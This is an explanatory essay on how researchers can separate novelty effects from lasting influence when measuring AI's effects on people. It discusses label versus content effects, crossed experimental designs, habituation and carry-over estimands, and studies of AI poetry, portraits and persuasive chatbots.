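# Separating novelty effects from substantive influence when measuring how AI affects people

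## What a measured effect of AI on people is made of

A novelty effect is the part of a person's reaction, favourable or hostile, that exists because an experience is new and that fades with familiarity. Researchers studying how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people measure how far a chatbot shifts opinions, how much readers like a machine-written story or how much comfort a companion app gives, often in a single session. They usually want to know the substantive influence, meaning the change in beliefs, feelings or behaviour that remains once people are familiar with the AI system. A measurement from a single session combines this influence with the novelty effect.

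In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) tested how readers' ratings of an author change when they are told that AI generated or edited part of the text. The study used 261 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, where people do small online tasks for pay, and 18 texts, from an apology letter to an encyclopedia entry. Participants read a text and rated its author for trustworthiness, competence and likability. They then saw a notice giving the share of the text that AI had generated or edited, such as 70%, with the sentences in question highlighted, and answered the same questions again. Ratings of the author fell, and they fell further when the stated share was larger. In fact, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had written every text in full, apart from light human corrections. The words were the same before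 and after the notice, and the same for readers who saw "10%" as for those who saw "90%".

Nakano and colleagues gave each person four texts, so their data can't show whether someone who read a hundred such poems, each with the same notice, would hold the last notice against the author as much as the first. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, a news release about other experiments on creative writing, leaves open whether the penalty will persist, diminish or reverse as such writing spreads.

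Familiarity with AI may matter. In the Japanese study, readers who reported more skill with AI marked the author down less. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early experiment with poems, found a smaller discount among people who knew tools such as ChatGPT well, though only for poems in the first person and on weak statistical evidence. But these comparisons are between different people. Someone who liked AI from the start has probably used it more, and might have been lenient at the first poem too. To see a reaction wear off, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

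### Five parts in one number

Part of any reaction is a content effect, the difference caused by what someone made or said when the stated source stays the same. An AI label is any statement telling people that a text, picture, song or conversation partner is AI. A label effect is the difference in reaction to identical content when only the stated source changes.

The content of an AI-written text and the label saying AI wrote it can have opposite effects on readers. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024, which used five poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the poets' poems 4.18. Among readers who saw a label on every poem, those told that a named poet wrote it gave ratings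 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program did. The AI label lowered a poem's ratings regardless of who wrote it, as Nature Asia noted in a press release on the original study.

Content favoured the machine by 1.12 points and the label favoured the human by 0.81, though some of the label's effect may come from the fame of the poets' names. If the two effects add up, an experiment that labelled every poem honestly would find a gap of about 0.3 points in the machine's favour. The researchers might then wrongly conclude that readers hardly care who writes their poems.

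Porter and Machery could attribute the 0.81 points to the label because they randomly assigned their 696 readers to the different versions, so the groups differed systematically in nothing else. The readers who saw no author's name served as a control group, which shows what happens without the treatment. An estimate from a few hundred people is still uncertain, and researchers often express that uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For this label effect, the interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.99 points. Because studies use different scales, researchers also often restate an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If ratings of poems had an SD of 1.5 points (an invented figure), 0.81 points would be a little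 over half an SD.

The novelty effect can be part of both the reaction to the content and the reaction to the label. A reader may enjoy an AI's poem because it is the first they have read, or react badly to an AI label because it is the first they have seen. One participant in the Japanese study wrote that this was their first poem by an AI and that they would like to try writing one with its help. Nakano and colleagues counted 69 comments out of 929 that expressed surprise, interest or admiration at what AI could do. Some of that admiration may last after the thrill of a first AI poem has worn off.

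A study also makes people pay closer attention than they usually would. Porter and Machery's readers scored every poem on fourteen qualities, including its imagery and rhythm. Someone who scrolls past a poem on a phone gives it a few seconds and may never wonder who wrote it, so the appeal of the words and the negative effect of the label could both be much weaker. Repeating the task with a hundred poems would not solve this, because readers who had to answer fourteen questions about each poem would still read every one unusually closely.

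Participants' expectations can also contribute to a measured effect. People guess what the researcher wants to find and may adjust their answers as a result. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such guesses demand characteristics. Porter and Machery's consent page announced a study of perceptions of authorship in poetry, so readers knew to pay attention to authorship. Nakano and colleagues were more careful and at first described their task as a survey on the quality of written messages, but they didn't disguise the purpose of the second round of ratings. A reader who has just learned that AI wrote 70% of a text, and then rates the same 27 statements again, can easily guess that the researchers expect a change.

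The readers whose notice gave a figure of 0% also answered everything twice, and many of them wrote that they now thought better of the author. This is evidence against the idea that repetition alone lowers ratings. It is not evidence against guessing, because a reader who can work out how "70%" is supposed to affect their ratings can do the same for "0%".

### Newness can raise a reaction or lower it

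Novelty sometimes inflates first-day results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment with chatbots that either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking version more engaging by 11 percentage points. After that, its appeal fell by 0.17 points a session.

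The relationship-avoiding version meanwhile gained 0.19 points a session. Unfamiliarity had apparently lowered its early scores, although people may also have discovered merits in it that take time to notice. Together the two drifts narrowed the gap by 0.36 points a session. At that rate, the opening advantage would disappear after about thirty conversations. Helpfulness ratings showed no clear difference between the versions and no clear drift.

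Suspicion can also lower a first reaction. *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) followed one runner through five sessions with a robot that set his pace. His rating of "fun" dipped slightly after the first session, while his willingness to use the robot again crept up, perhaps because his initial scepticism faded. One man's answers prove nothing about runners in general. But if that reading is right, the robot's newness raised his first rating of fun and lowered his initial willingness to use it again, so subtracting a fixed amount for novelty would have made the willingness score less accurate.

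Clumsiness with a new tool, like suspicion of it, can hide the tool's benefit at first. In an invented example, an office worker tries an AI drafting tool on Monday, spends the morning hunting through menus and finishes fewer letters than colleagues who work without it. A month later, the same worker finishes more than they do. Researchers who ran only a one-day trial would have concluded that the tool slows people down.

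### What is easily mistaken for novelty

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repeated exposure. It is one way a novelty effect disappears, but it also weakens responses that never depended on novelty, such as the pleasure of hearing a favourite song. A weaker response also does not mean that the influence has gone. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (Wang, 2026) reports on AI-made videos that show people a version of themselves to encourage them to exercise. The videos motivated people at first, and by the time people grew numb to them, they had adopted the self in the video as their own goal. A researcher who tracked only the reaction to each video would have wrongly concluded that the videos had failed.

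Fatigue produces a similar curve, since a tired reader may score everything lower by the ninetieth poem. Testing the reader again after a night's sleep would help separate fatigue from familiarity, because sleep relieves only the fatigue. Mixing human poems in with the machine's would also help, since a tired reader gives those lower scores too.

A change of belief can also fade after exposure ends. Suppose a chatbot moves someone's view of a tax by 10 points, and 4 points remain a month later. The person didn't use the chatbot again in that month, and lost the other 6 points by forgetting the arguments or hearing better ones. This loss is not a novelty effect, because novelty wears off as people become familiar with a chatbot through further contact.

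Finally, some readers prefer work made by people and will continue to. Of the comments that Nakano and colleagues collected, 103 were complaints that the author had not made enough effort, and 71 were about a lack of human warmth or sincerity. One reader doubted that an apology could be sincere if AI had helped with it even a little. None of these objections depends on AI being new, so the penalty they cause could be just as large for a reader's hundredth poem as for the first. The comments suggest that part of the measured drop will last, but they don't show how much, because people's stated reasons are a poor guide to what moved their ratings.

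### Where the idea comes from

People have suspected for about a century that a study can produce the effect it measures. In 1924, the US National Research Council began testing whether better lighting raised output at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago. In the textbook account, output rose with every change in lighting, even when the experimenters dimmed the lamps, because the workers were responding to the experiment itself. This became known as the Hawthorne effect.

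*Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2009) analyses lighting data that experts thought had been destroyed until the two economists traced them to archives in Milwaukee and Boston. It calls the well-known pattern in those experiments "entirely fictional". New lighting always started on a Monday, and output rose sharply on Mondays whether or not the lighting had changed. Output also fell when the experiments paused for the summer, but in the second summer it fell similarly in the other rooms, which had already left the experiment. The remaining evidence of an effect is weak. Output was 3 to 4% above its starting level while experiments were under way, but this difference disappears under stricter controls for room and season. Workers also responded slightly more to changes in artificial light than to changes in daylight. A short Harvard note on the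 paper, with the same title (2009), rightly objects to the headline that being watched may not affect behaviour after all, since the original studies were too weak to settle that question.

Education researchers faced a problem closer to the one AI poses. In 1983 Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared lessons through newer media with conventional teaching, and concluded that media do not influence learning. Oklahoma State University's *The “Media Debate”* quotes his comparison with a grocery truck, which delivers food without changing anyone's nutrition. Clark attributed the apparent advantages of new media partly to teaching methods, which had often changed along with the medium, and partly to novelty, because pupils try harder with an unfamiliar device until they get used to it. He urged researchers to stop running such comparisons, which was drastic, since better controls and longer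 studies can at least reduce the problem.

Websites later made it possible to watch a reaction wear off day by day. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed page to a random group of users and the old page to the rest. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes one on Microsoft's msn.com, where a button for the Mail app replaced the button for Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the gain then shrank rapidly. The extra clicks probably reflected confusion rather than enthusiasm. The researchers believe that people who were used to reaching their email that way got the wrong program, tried again, and tried the neighbouring button too (its clicks rose by 27%) until they learned what had changed. Microsoft stopped the test early.

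Sadeghi and colleagues discuss the novelty effect alongside a primacy effect, in which engagement grows as people adopt an innovation, as it would for the office worker with the drafting tool. They also warn against reading too much into a downward trend in a graph. For total clicks on the page, the first day's confidence interval overlapped with those for nearly all the later days, so one could not tell by eye alone whether the effect had faded.

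Causes other than novelty can produce the same decline. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), which draws on thousands of tests, found novelty effects most often after big changes, after new notifications, and in recommendation lists with few candidates, such as "People You May Know". The term "novelty effect" fits that last case badly, because a list of acquaintances presumably loses its appeal once users have added the people they wanted, and this would happen even if the list were thoroughly familiar. Tests that start on a weekend can also show a decline that closely resembles a novelty effect, much as the Mondays at Hawthorne produced a rise. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses the problem for people who make repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. It proposes staggering when they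 gain and lose that help, so that researchers can estimate several distinct effects over time.

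## Choosing which effect to estimate

The question "How much does AI influence people?" has several correct answers. In an invented example, a campaign group runs a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge. The group could measure how persuasive the chatbot's arguments are regardless of who makes them, how far the chatbot moves voters who know they are talking to AI, or how far it moves voters who choose to keep talking to it for three months. These effects could be 12, 9 and 3 points, respectively.

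A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Researchers have to choose it before they choose a method, because the method limits what they can calculate. For example, an experiment with one conversation per person can't measure the effect after three months, however many people take part.

A vague name for an effect can hide the fact that nobody has chosen which effect to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the term "uplift", which RAND, a research institute, uses for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute used it for the help AI might give people planning serious harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, without measuring human performance. "Uplift" figures from these three organisations are therefore not comparable.

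### Whether the reaction to the label counts

Accurately labeling each of Porter and Machery's poems as human or AI-written would probably have removed most of ChatGPT's lead over the poets. People disagree about whether the lead with labels or the lead without them should count as AI's influence.

On one view, the reaction to "it's AI" is contamination that a good study removes. The best argument for this view is that the reaction has nothing to do with what the AI made. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) argues that a label gives an item's category but no evidence about the item itself. A reader who marks a poem down after seeing the label, for example, has learned nothing new about its rhythm. The reaction also depends on what else people think they are seeing, which makes it a poor measure of any one item. The same paper describes an experiment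 by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of a person or of AI. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles.

An AI label can also raise people's expectations without improving their results. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who believed that AI was supporting a computer input device expected to perform better with it, but neither their measured performance nor their own assessments afterwards improved. A company that surveyed only expectations would credit its product with a benefit that doesn't exist. The paper calls for designs that separate a system's benefits from people's expectations, for example by giving a control group a sham version.

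On the opposing view, people's reaction to AI is part of its influence wherever they will know the source. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had people talk with a persuasive chatbot and then asked them whom they had been talking to. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% to 99% said an AI chatbot. European Union law now also requires providers to make sure users know they are talking to AI. An estimate that excludes people's reaction to AI therefore describes a conversation that hardly anyone will have.

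A label can also inform readers about how a work was made, even if it adds nothing about the text itself. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 Americans each read one of two very short stories and estimated how long the author had spent on it. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the label named a human writer, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes when the label named an AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had written both stories, so the AI label made readers' estimates more accurate. It didn't reliably change how much they liked the story, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Someone who receives an apology may care much more about how long it took to write. A researcher who treats that reaction as contamination is deciding for the recipient that effort doesn't matter.

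Medical researchers have had a similar argument about placebos. In 1967 the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which test a causal hypothesis, from pragmatic trials, which inform a choice between treatments. *Making trials matter* describes the distinction as a response to trials whose results applied poorly outside the laboratory. An explanatory trial of a painkiller gives the control group a dummy pill, so that both groups hope for relief and only the drug differs. But patients in ordinary care know what they are taking, and their hopes also affect how they feel. *Real-world evidence* cites reporting guidelines that count such beliefs as part of a treatment's effect in usual care, and infers that a pragmatic trial can hardly ever keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting.

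Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Cherkin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* that the research question, rather than a list of approved methods, should determine design choices such as whether participants know which group they are in. In a review of 57 pain trials reported as pragmatic or as comparing effectiveness, about a quarter kept participants from knowing their group.

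The same advice works for AI. Removing the reaction to the label gives an estimate of how the words would affect people who didn't know, or didn't care, that AI wrote them, which suits a psychologist who wants to know why certain arguments persuade. A health service deciding whether to offer its patients a chatbot should count the reaction, because it needs to know what will happen when people use the system knowing what it is. It should still find out how patients react once they are used to the chatbot, because part of a label effect can be novelty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this possibility about their own study, which also tested a notice revealing the chatbot's persuasive aim. They warn that the notice may have less effect as people get used to it.

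Hiding the source doesn't quite isolate the effect of content alone either, because people guess the source. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human or AI, and then named a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when everyone else judged the same pictures. Believing that a human made a picture may have led people to like it more, or liking it may have led them to believe that a human made it. For a picture in a social media feed, where labels are often missing, the useful estimand may be the combined effect of the picture and people's guesses about its source.

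### Whether people have a choice

Most experiments require people to read the text or talk to the chatbot. In ordinary life people can ignore it, and some never come across the part that would influence them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a chatbot that people used for their own purposes and that had a hidden instruction to argue for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Only 44% of the people who got this chatbot had at least one conversation in which it argued its side.

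The effect of being given the chatbot and the effect of hearing its arguments are separate estimands. Suppose that people who got such a chatbot moved by 2 points on average (an invented figure). If those who never heard an argument didn't move, the 44% who heard one must have moved by an average of about 4.5 points. A regulator who wants to know what the product does to its users needs the 2-point figure, while a researcher who wants to know how persuasive the arguments are needs something closer to 4.5.

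Neither number shows what would happen if everyone had to listen. People whose conversations drift towards politics probably differ from people who ask only for recipes. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) addresses this problem in an experiment using information about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants first said which information they wanted, and the researchers then randomly gave them either that information or information they had not chosen. This lets researchers estimate the effect of a piece of information separately for people who want it and people who don't.

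How much the choice of effect matters may depend on the outcome being measured. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports one experiment in which people could request AI advice and another in which they received it regardless. In both, exposure to the advice raised confidence in the AI. Changes in self-confidence were less consistent. When people could choose, those who declined the advice became more confident in themselves, while those who requested it stayed about the same. An experiment that gives everyone advice can't show that difference, because no one can decline.

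A label might also reduce a chatbot's influence mainly by deterring people from using it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds of chat before moving on, and acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether a disclosure would stop people from engaging at all. If half the public closed the chat when they saw the "AI" label, the chatbot's total influence could halve without any change in its effect on those who stayed.

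In a passage that *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* quotes, Schwartz and Lellouch recommend that a pragmatic trial draw its patients from the group to which its conclusions will apply. For a companion app, that group is the people who would download it. A trial on a random sample of adults would instead estimate the app's average effect on a population made up mostly of people who would never open it.

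### First encounters and established use

A study's conclusion can depend on when the effect is measured. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a month-long experiment in which people found emotional conversations with a chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session. Averaged over the month, the difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Someone choosing a feature for the first impression it makes could reasonably draw a different conclusion from these results than someone choosing it for regular users.

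In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Maggie Wang and Mike Baiocchi of Stanford University define the possible effects exactly by comparing what the same person would do at a given time after different histories of exposure. Nobody can live through more than one history, so researchers assign people to histories at random and compare the groups' averages. Wang and Baiocchi had doctors and diagnostic software in mind, but their definitions also apply to effects on people's opinions.

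In an invented example, a chatbot argues for the same policy once a week. In week 8, researchers measure support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 100 in four groups:

- people who have never used the chatbot (*N*, for never) average 50;
- people who use it for the first time that week (*F*, for first) average 58;
- people who have used it every week, including week 8 (*E*, for every) average 54;
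- people who used it every week up to week 7 and then stopped (*S*, for stopped) average 53.

Four comparisons between these groups give the four effects.

| Effect | Symbol | Comparison | Value in week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global effect | τ | *E* − *N* | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Immediate effect | δ | *F* − *N* | 58 − 50 = 8 |
| Habituation effect | Δ | *E* − *F* | 54 − 58 = −4 |
| Carry-over effect | λ | *S* − *N* | 53 − 50 = 3 |

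The global effect is the effect of using the chatbot throughout. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, τ = δ + Δ, because *F* cancels out of (*F* − *N*) + (*E* − *F*). Here, 4 = 8 + (−4). A campaign that tested its chatbot only on newcomers would expect it to add 8 points of support among regular users, but it would add 4.

Basse, Ding and Toulis's *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019) had already covered treatments that people get used to. Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design builds on theirs and can also estimate the global and carry-over effects.

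*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) calls the carry-over effect the skilling effect. If doctors who lose an algorithm after months of use make worse decisions than doctors who never had it, the effect is negative and suggests that they have lost skill. The comparison with people who never had the tool is essential because, as the researchers point out, performance can fall when AI is withdrawn simply because a useful tool is missing, as anyone's arithmetic slows down without a calculator. They also stress that the comparison group changes over time. If news coverage had raised support among people who never used the chatbot from 50 to 53, with the other groups unchanged, the global effect would have been 1 instead of 4, although nobody had lost an opinion that the chatbot gave them.

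The immediate and habituation effects can have opposite signs, and either can be the positive one. In the example, the chatbot works at once, but repeated use weakens the effect. For the office worker with the new drafting tool, the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive. In either case, the two effects could nearly cancel, leaving a global effect near zero.

Despite its name, the habituation effect includes every effect of repeated exposure on people, not just boredom. A doctor who has come to trust an algorithm too much and a doctor who ignores it out of irritation may both make worse decisions than a first-time user. So a habituation effect of −4 doesn't mean that 4 of the newcomers' 8 points were novelty. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out the cause.

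The global effect can fall between two dates for reasons other than repeated exposure. Suppose a chatbot's effect was 10 points in week 1, when all its users were new to it. By week 8, the global effect has fallen to 4, and the immediate effect, measured among people who had never used this chatbot before, has fallen to 8. Of the 6-point drop in the global effect, 4 points come from repeated exposure (a habituation effect of −4) and 2 come from something else. Perhaps the week 8 newcomers had already used similar chatbots, or a rival campaign had started in the meantime. Without a group of late starters, researchers would have attributed all 6 points to repeated use.

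### How rarely trials check

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, and the median participant made 28 decisions, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the help stopped.

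In this quick review, Elicit, an AI tool for literature searches, found and screened the papers, and one person checked the data it extracted. That check changed Elicit's answer about repeated exposure for 36 trials, so the figure of 51 could easily be off by a few. The review covered only help with yes-or-no decisions and numerical judgements, and it left out trials in which people created art, music or writing. The share could differ in research on persuasion or companionship.

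The definitions are similarly limited, because Wang and Baiocchi assume an algorithm that recommends one discrete decision and stays the same throughout the trial. They note that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, break these assumptions because they generate free text in response to the user's input and can adapt to the user over time. Researchers can still compare the same four groups. But if the chatbot draws on earlier conversations, its responses to a regular user in week 8 can reflect a history that a newcomer doesn't have. The habituation effect then mixes changes in the person with changes in the chatbot. Switching off the memory and fixing the model version would remove that problem, but the trial would then test a different product from the one people use.

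### When opinions accumulate

Opinions add a further complication because the effects of earlier conversations partly persist. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Less remains after longer gaps, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an effect of 12.9 points immediately after the conversation and 1.9 points at a median of ten months. People who talk to a chatbot every week will therefore start each conversation with much of the last one's effect remaining.

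The habituation effect in the example therefore understates how much regular users' response to a session fell. They averaged 54 after their eighth session and would have averaged about 53 without it, like the group that stopped in week 7. The eighth session thus added only about 1 point, whereas a first session added 8. This is a fall of about 7 points, but the habituation effect is only 4 because the carry-over effect raises the regular users' average by about 3.

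In general, the latest session adds *E* − *S*, which equals τ − λ. A first session adds δ, so responsiveness has fallen by δ − (τ − λ), which equals λ − Δ. The habituation effect measures this fall exactly when nothing carries over (λ = 0), but can have the wrong sign when a lot does. If the regular users had reached 63 and those who stopped 62, with the other groups unchanged, the habituation effect would be +5, as if people had grown more responsive, although the eighth session would again have added only 1 point.

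Even the corrected figure has two possible explanations. Regular users may have stopped responding to the chatbot, or they may have already heard its best arguments for this policy. Researchers can tell these apart by using a fresh topic in each session and measuring opinion on that topic alone. If regular users move by 8 points on a policy the chatbot has never discussed with them, they are as responsive as ever and had already absorbed the earlier arguments. If they move by 1 point, their response to the chatbot has weakened. The topics need to be unrelated, since arguments for cheaper buses may also win support for cheaper trains. Researchers should also randomize the order of topics for each person, so that the easiest topic doesn't always come first.

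*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) includes a short test of this kind. People answered ten quiz questions while a persuader, either a human with a financial incentive or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, steered them towards a right or a wrong answer. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the humans. The rate at which they followed Claude then fell by about 1 point with each question, while the rate for the humans held steady. The decline can't be due to people having already absorbed Claude's arguments, because every question was new. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since it should have affected people with human persuaders as well.

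Claude apparently became less persuasive because people learned that it was unreliable, although fading novelty could also cause such a decline. Its success fell by 1.58 points a question when it argued for wrong answers. When it argued for right ones, the fall was 0.45 points and could have been chance. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6% before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that track record affected the persuasiveness of language models more than that of human persuaders.

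Distrust that people learn from experience with a system is part of how they respond once they know it, so it counts as substantive influence. Treating it as a novelty effect would lead researchers to wrongly expect the same decline in persuasiveness from a chatbot that had always told the truth. A study could separate learned distrust from novelty by giving some participants a persuader that argues only for right answers. If its success still fell from one new question to the next, participants could not have been reacting to its lies.

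## Separating the AI label from the content

In a crossed design, researchers randomise the actual source of a text and its stated source independently. Participants are randomly assigned to read a text by AI or by a person, and separately assigned to be told that it came from one or the other. Half of the participants therefore see a false label, but researchers can estimate the label effect and the content effect from the same data.

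### The arithmetic of four groups

In an invented example, four groups of readers rate a short text from 0 to 100.

| | Called human | Called AI | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Human text | 68 | 63 | −5 |
| Content effect | +2 | +1 | |

The two ratings in each row are for the same text under different labels. Labeling the AI text "AI" instead of "human" lowers its rating by 6 points (from 70 to 64), and the same change lowers the human text's rating by 5 points (from 68 to 63). When the two texts have the same label, as they do within each column, the AI text rates slightly higher, by 2 points (70 vs. 68) when readers think a person wrote what they are reading and by 1 point (64 vs. 63) when they think AI did.

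The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, −6 − (−5) = −1 point. This means the AI label has a slightly larger negative effect on the AI text than on the human text. Subtracting the content effects gives the same number, 1 − 2 = −1.

Readers rated the AI text higher under either label, but an experiment that labeled both texts honestly would suggest that they prefer human writing. It would include only two of the four groups, the AI text labeled AI (64) and the human text labeled human (68), which gives a gap of −4. The gap between honestly labeled texts is always the sum of the average content effect and the average label effect, here +1.5 and −5.5, so an experiment with only honest labels can't show how much each effect contributed.

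### A crossed experiment with portraits

In *Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a crossed experiment they ran with 817 US adults in December 2023. They collected stock photographs of 12 people and used the Remini app to generate new portraits of the same people. Each participant rated three portraits, either all real or all AI-made. The caption said either that an AI tool had generated the image from real photos of the person, or that a firm called Stunning Headshots LLC had taken the photo.

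On a quality scale from 1 to 7, the AI portraits scored 0.21 points higher than the photographs, and the AI caption lowered scores by 0.15 points. The researchers' statistical model implies these averages:

| | Credited to the firm | Captioned as AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI portrait | 5.42 | 5.32 |
| Real photograph | 5.27 | 5.07 |

With honest captions, the AI portraits would have led by only 0.206 − 0.149, or about 0.06 points. Long and colleagues call this a modest net advantage, but its margin of error is roughly ±0.2 points, so a comparison using only honest captions could not have shown which kind of portrait people preferred. The crossed design could show this because it compared portraits under the same caption.

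In an exploratory analysis, people who said they knew little about AI marked the captioned portraits down, while people who said they knew a lot rated them more favourably. Participants described their knowledge only after seeing the portraits, so the portraits may have influenced their answers. But if familiarity with AI does reduce the penalty, the penalty could be smaller today than in 2023.

### What the labels say

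A label effect is a difference between responses to two labels, so it also depends on the wording of the human label. "Stunning Headshots LLC" suggests skill and expense. A caption crediting a friend with a phone might have produced a smaller effect.

A third group that sees no label helps show which of the two labels moved the ratings. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news headlines. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. The researchers told participants that the comments came from a human, from AI, from a human with AI assistance or from AI with human assistance, or told them nothing about the source. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

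On a scale from 1 to 5, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 when called human, 2.53 when called AI and 2.40 with no label. An experiment with only the first two groups would have found a label effect of −0.82, and researchers would probably have called it a penalty for AI. The unlabelled group suggests that readers were instead lenient towards people. For comments with sound logic, the label made almost no difference (3.77 for human and 3.81 for AI). Averaging the two types of comment would give a label effect of about −0.4, which is wrong for both.

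Small changes in a label's wording can matter as much as the choice between a human label and an AI label. The flawed comments averaged 3.37 when labeled "human with AI assistance" and 2.59 when labeled "AI with human assistance". When asked how the comments were produced, readers who saw the first label tended to describe human opinions that AI had polished, while those who saw the second tended to describe AI output that a person had checked. "Made with AI" likewise allows for a human maker, unlike "made by AI". A platform that plans to use one of these labels should test its exact wording.

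### When people see the label, and on how many items

A label shown beforehand can affect how people take in the content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a crossed experiment in which 30 people looked at 240 faces. Half of the faces were real and half were AI-made, and each carried the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label. On AI-made faces, a label led viewers to pause their gaze about 4% more often and for about 5% less time per pause. A label shown after someone has looked at the picture can't have this effect.

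Showing the label afterwards lets each person rate the same item twice and serve as their own comparison. Nakano and colleagues used this method for their notices about AI-written text. But it measures how people revise an opinion they have already given, which may differ from the opinion they would have formed if they had known the source from the start. It also makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. Researchers should choose the timing that matches the situation they want to understand. Showing the label afterwards fits a reader who learns from a news report that AI wrote last year's favourite novel, while showing it from the start fits a shopper who sees "AI-generated" under a poster.

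A study needs fewer participants if each person sees several items under different labels, which is how the face experiment could use only 30. But people who see human and AI labels side by side learn what the study is about, and if some labels are visibly wrong, they may stop trusting the rest. Labelling some items can also change how people interpret the unlabelled ones. Earlier misinformation research, summarised in the face paper, found that when only some items carried a warning, participants found the rest more credible, even after the labelling policy had been explained to them. So an unlabelled picture among labelled ones is a poor substitute for a picture in a feed with no labels.

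Using a single item avoids these problems but makes the result depend on that item. Long and colleagues found a sensible compromise by showing each person three portraits with the same kind of caption. Their results do not depend on one portrait, and no participant saw both kinds of caption.

### False labels and debriefing

A fully crossed design requires researchers to mislead people. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) avoided this by labelling images truthfully or not at all. They had 2,870 UK adults read a real article about protests in California, illustrated with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. The photograph appeared with or without its credit, and the AI image with or without a label saying that AI had generated it. Participants then decided whether to sign up for the publisher's newsletter.

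Because the design used only truthful labels, no one saw a real photograph labeled as AI, so the experiment can't show what effect that would have. The labels also aren't equivalent, since a credit to a photographer and a notice about AI tell readers different things. The researchers still concealed that the image might be AI-made and that they wouldn't send the newsletter. They didn't mention either beforehand, but explained both at the end.

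Debriefing, in which researchers explain a study to its participants afterward, matters most when the study has used false labels. Nahar and colleagues used a notice to tell participants that the study had involved deception, why it had, and who had really written the comments. Without a debriefing, people might leave a study with a false belief that the researchers gave them. Debriefing may also affect later studies. Many people on paid survey sites take part in study after study, and those who have repeatedly learned that a label was false have good reason to doubt the next one.

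### People without a label still guess

People in an unlabelled group usually still have a view about the source, so the group is not truly blind. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment, for instance, nearly everyone knew without a label that they were talking to AI.

People can also suspect AI where there is none. In the news experiment, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said that AI had generated it, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label. Some of these answers may be guesses, because the question allowed only "yes" or "no" and random guessing would produce 50%. Either way, not everyone who saw the photograph without a credit believed it was real.

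The face experiment had a different problem, which was that viewers could probably tell which faces were AI-made without a label. It used AI faces that an online panel had reliably recognised as AI-made, with an average rating of 78 on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 100 (definitely AI). Viewers who saw these faces labelled "Made by a human" therefore had good reason not to believe the label.

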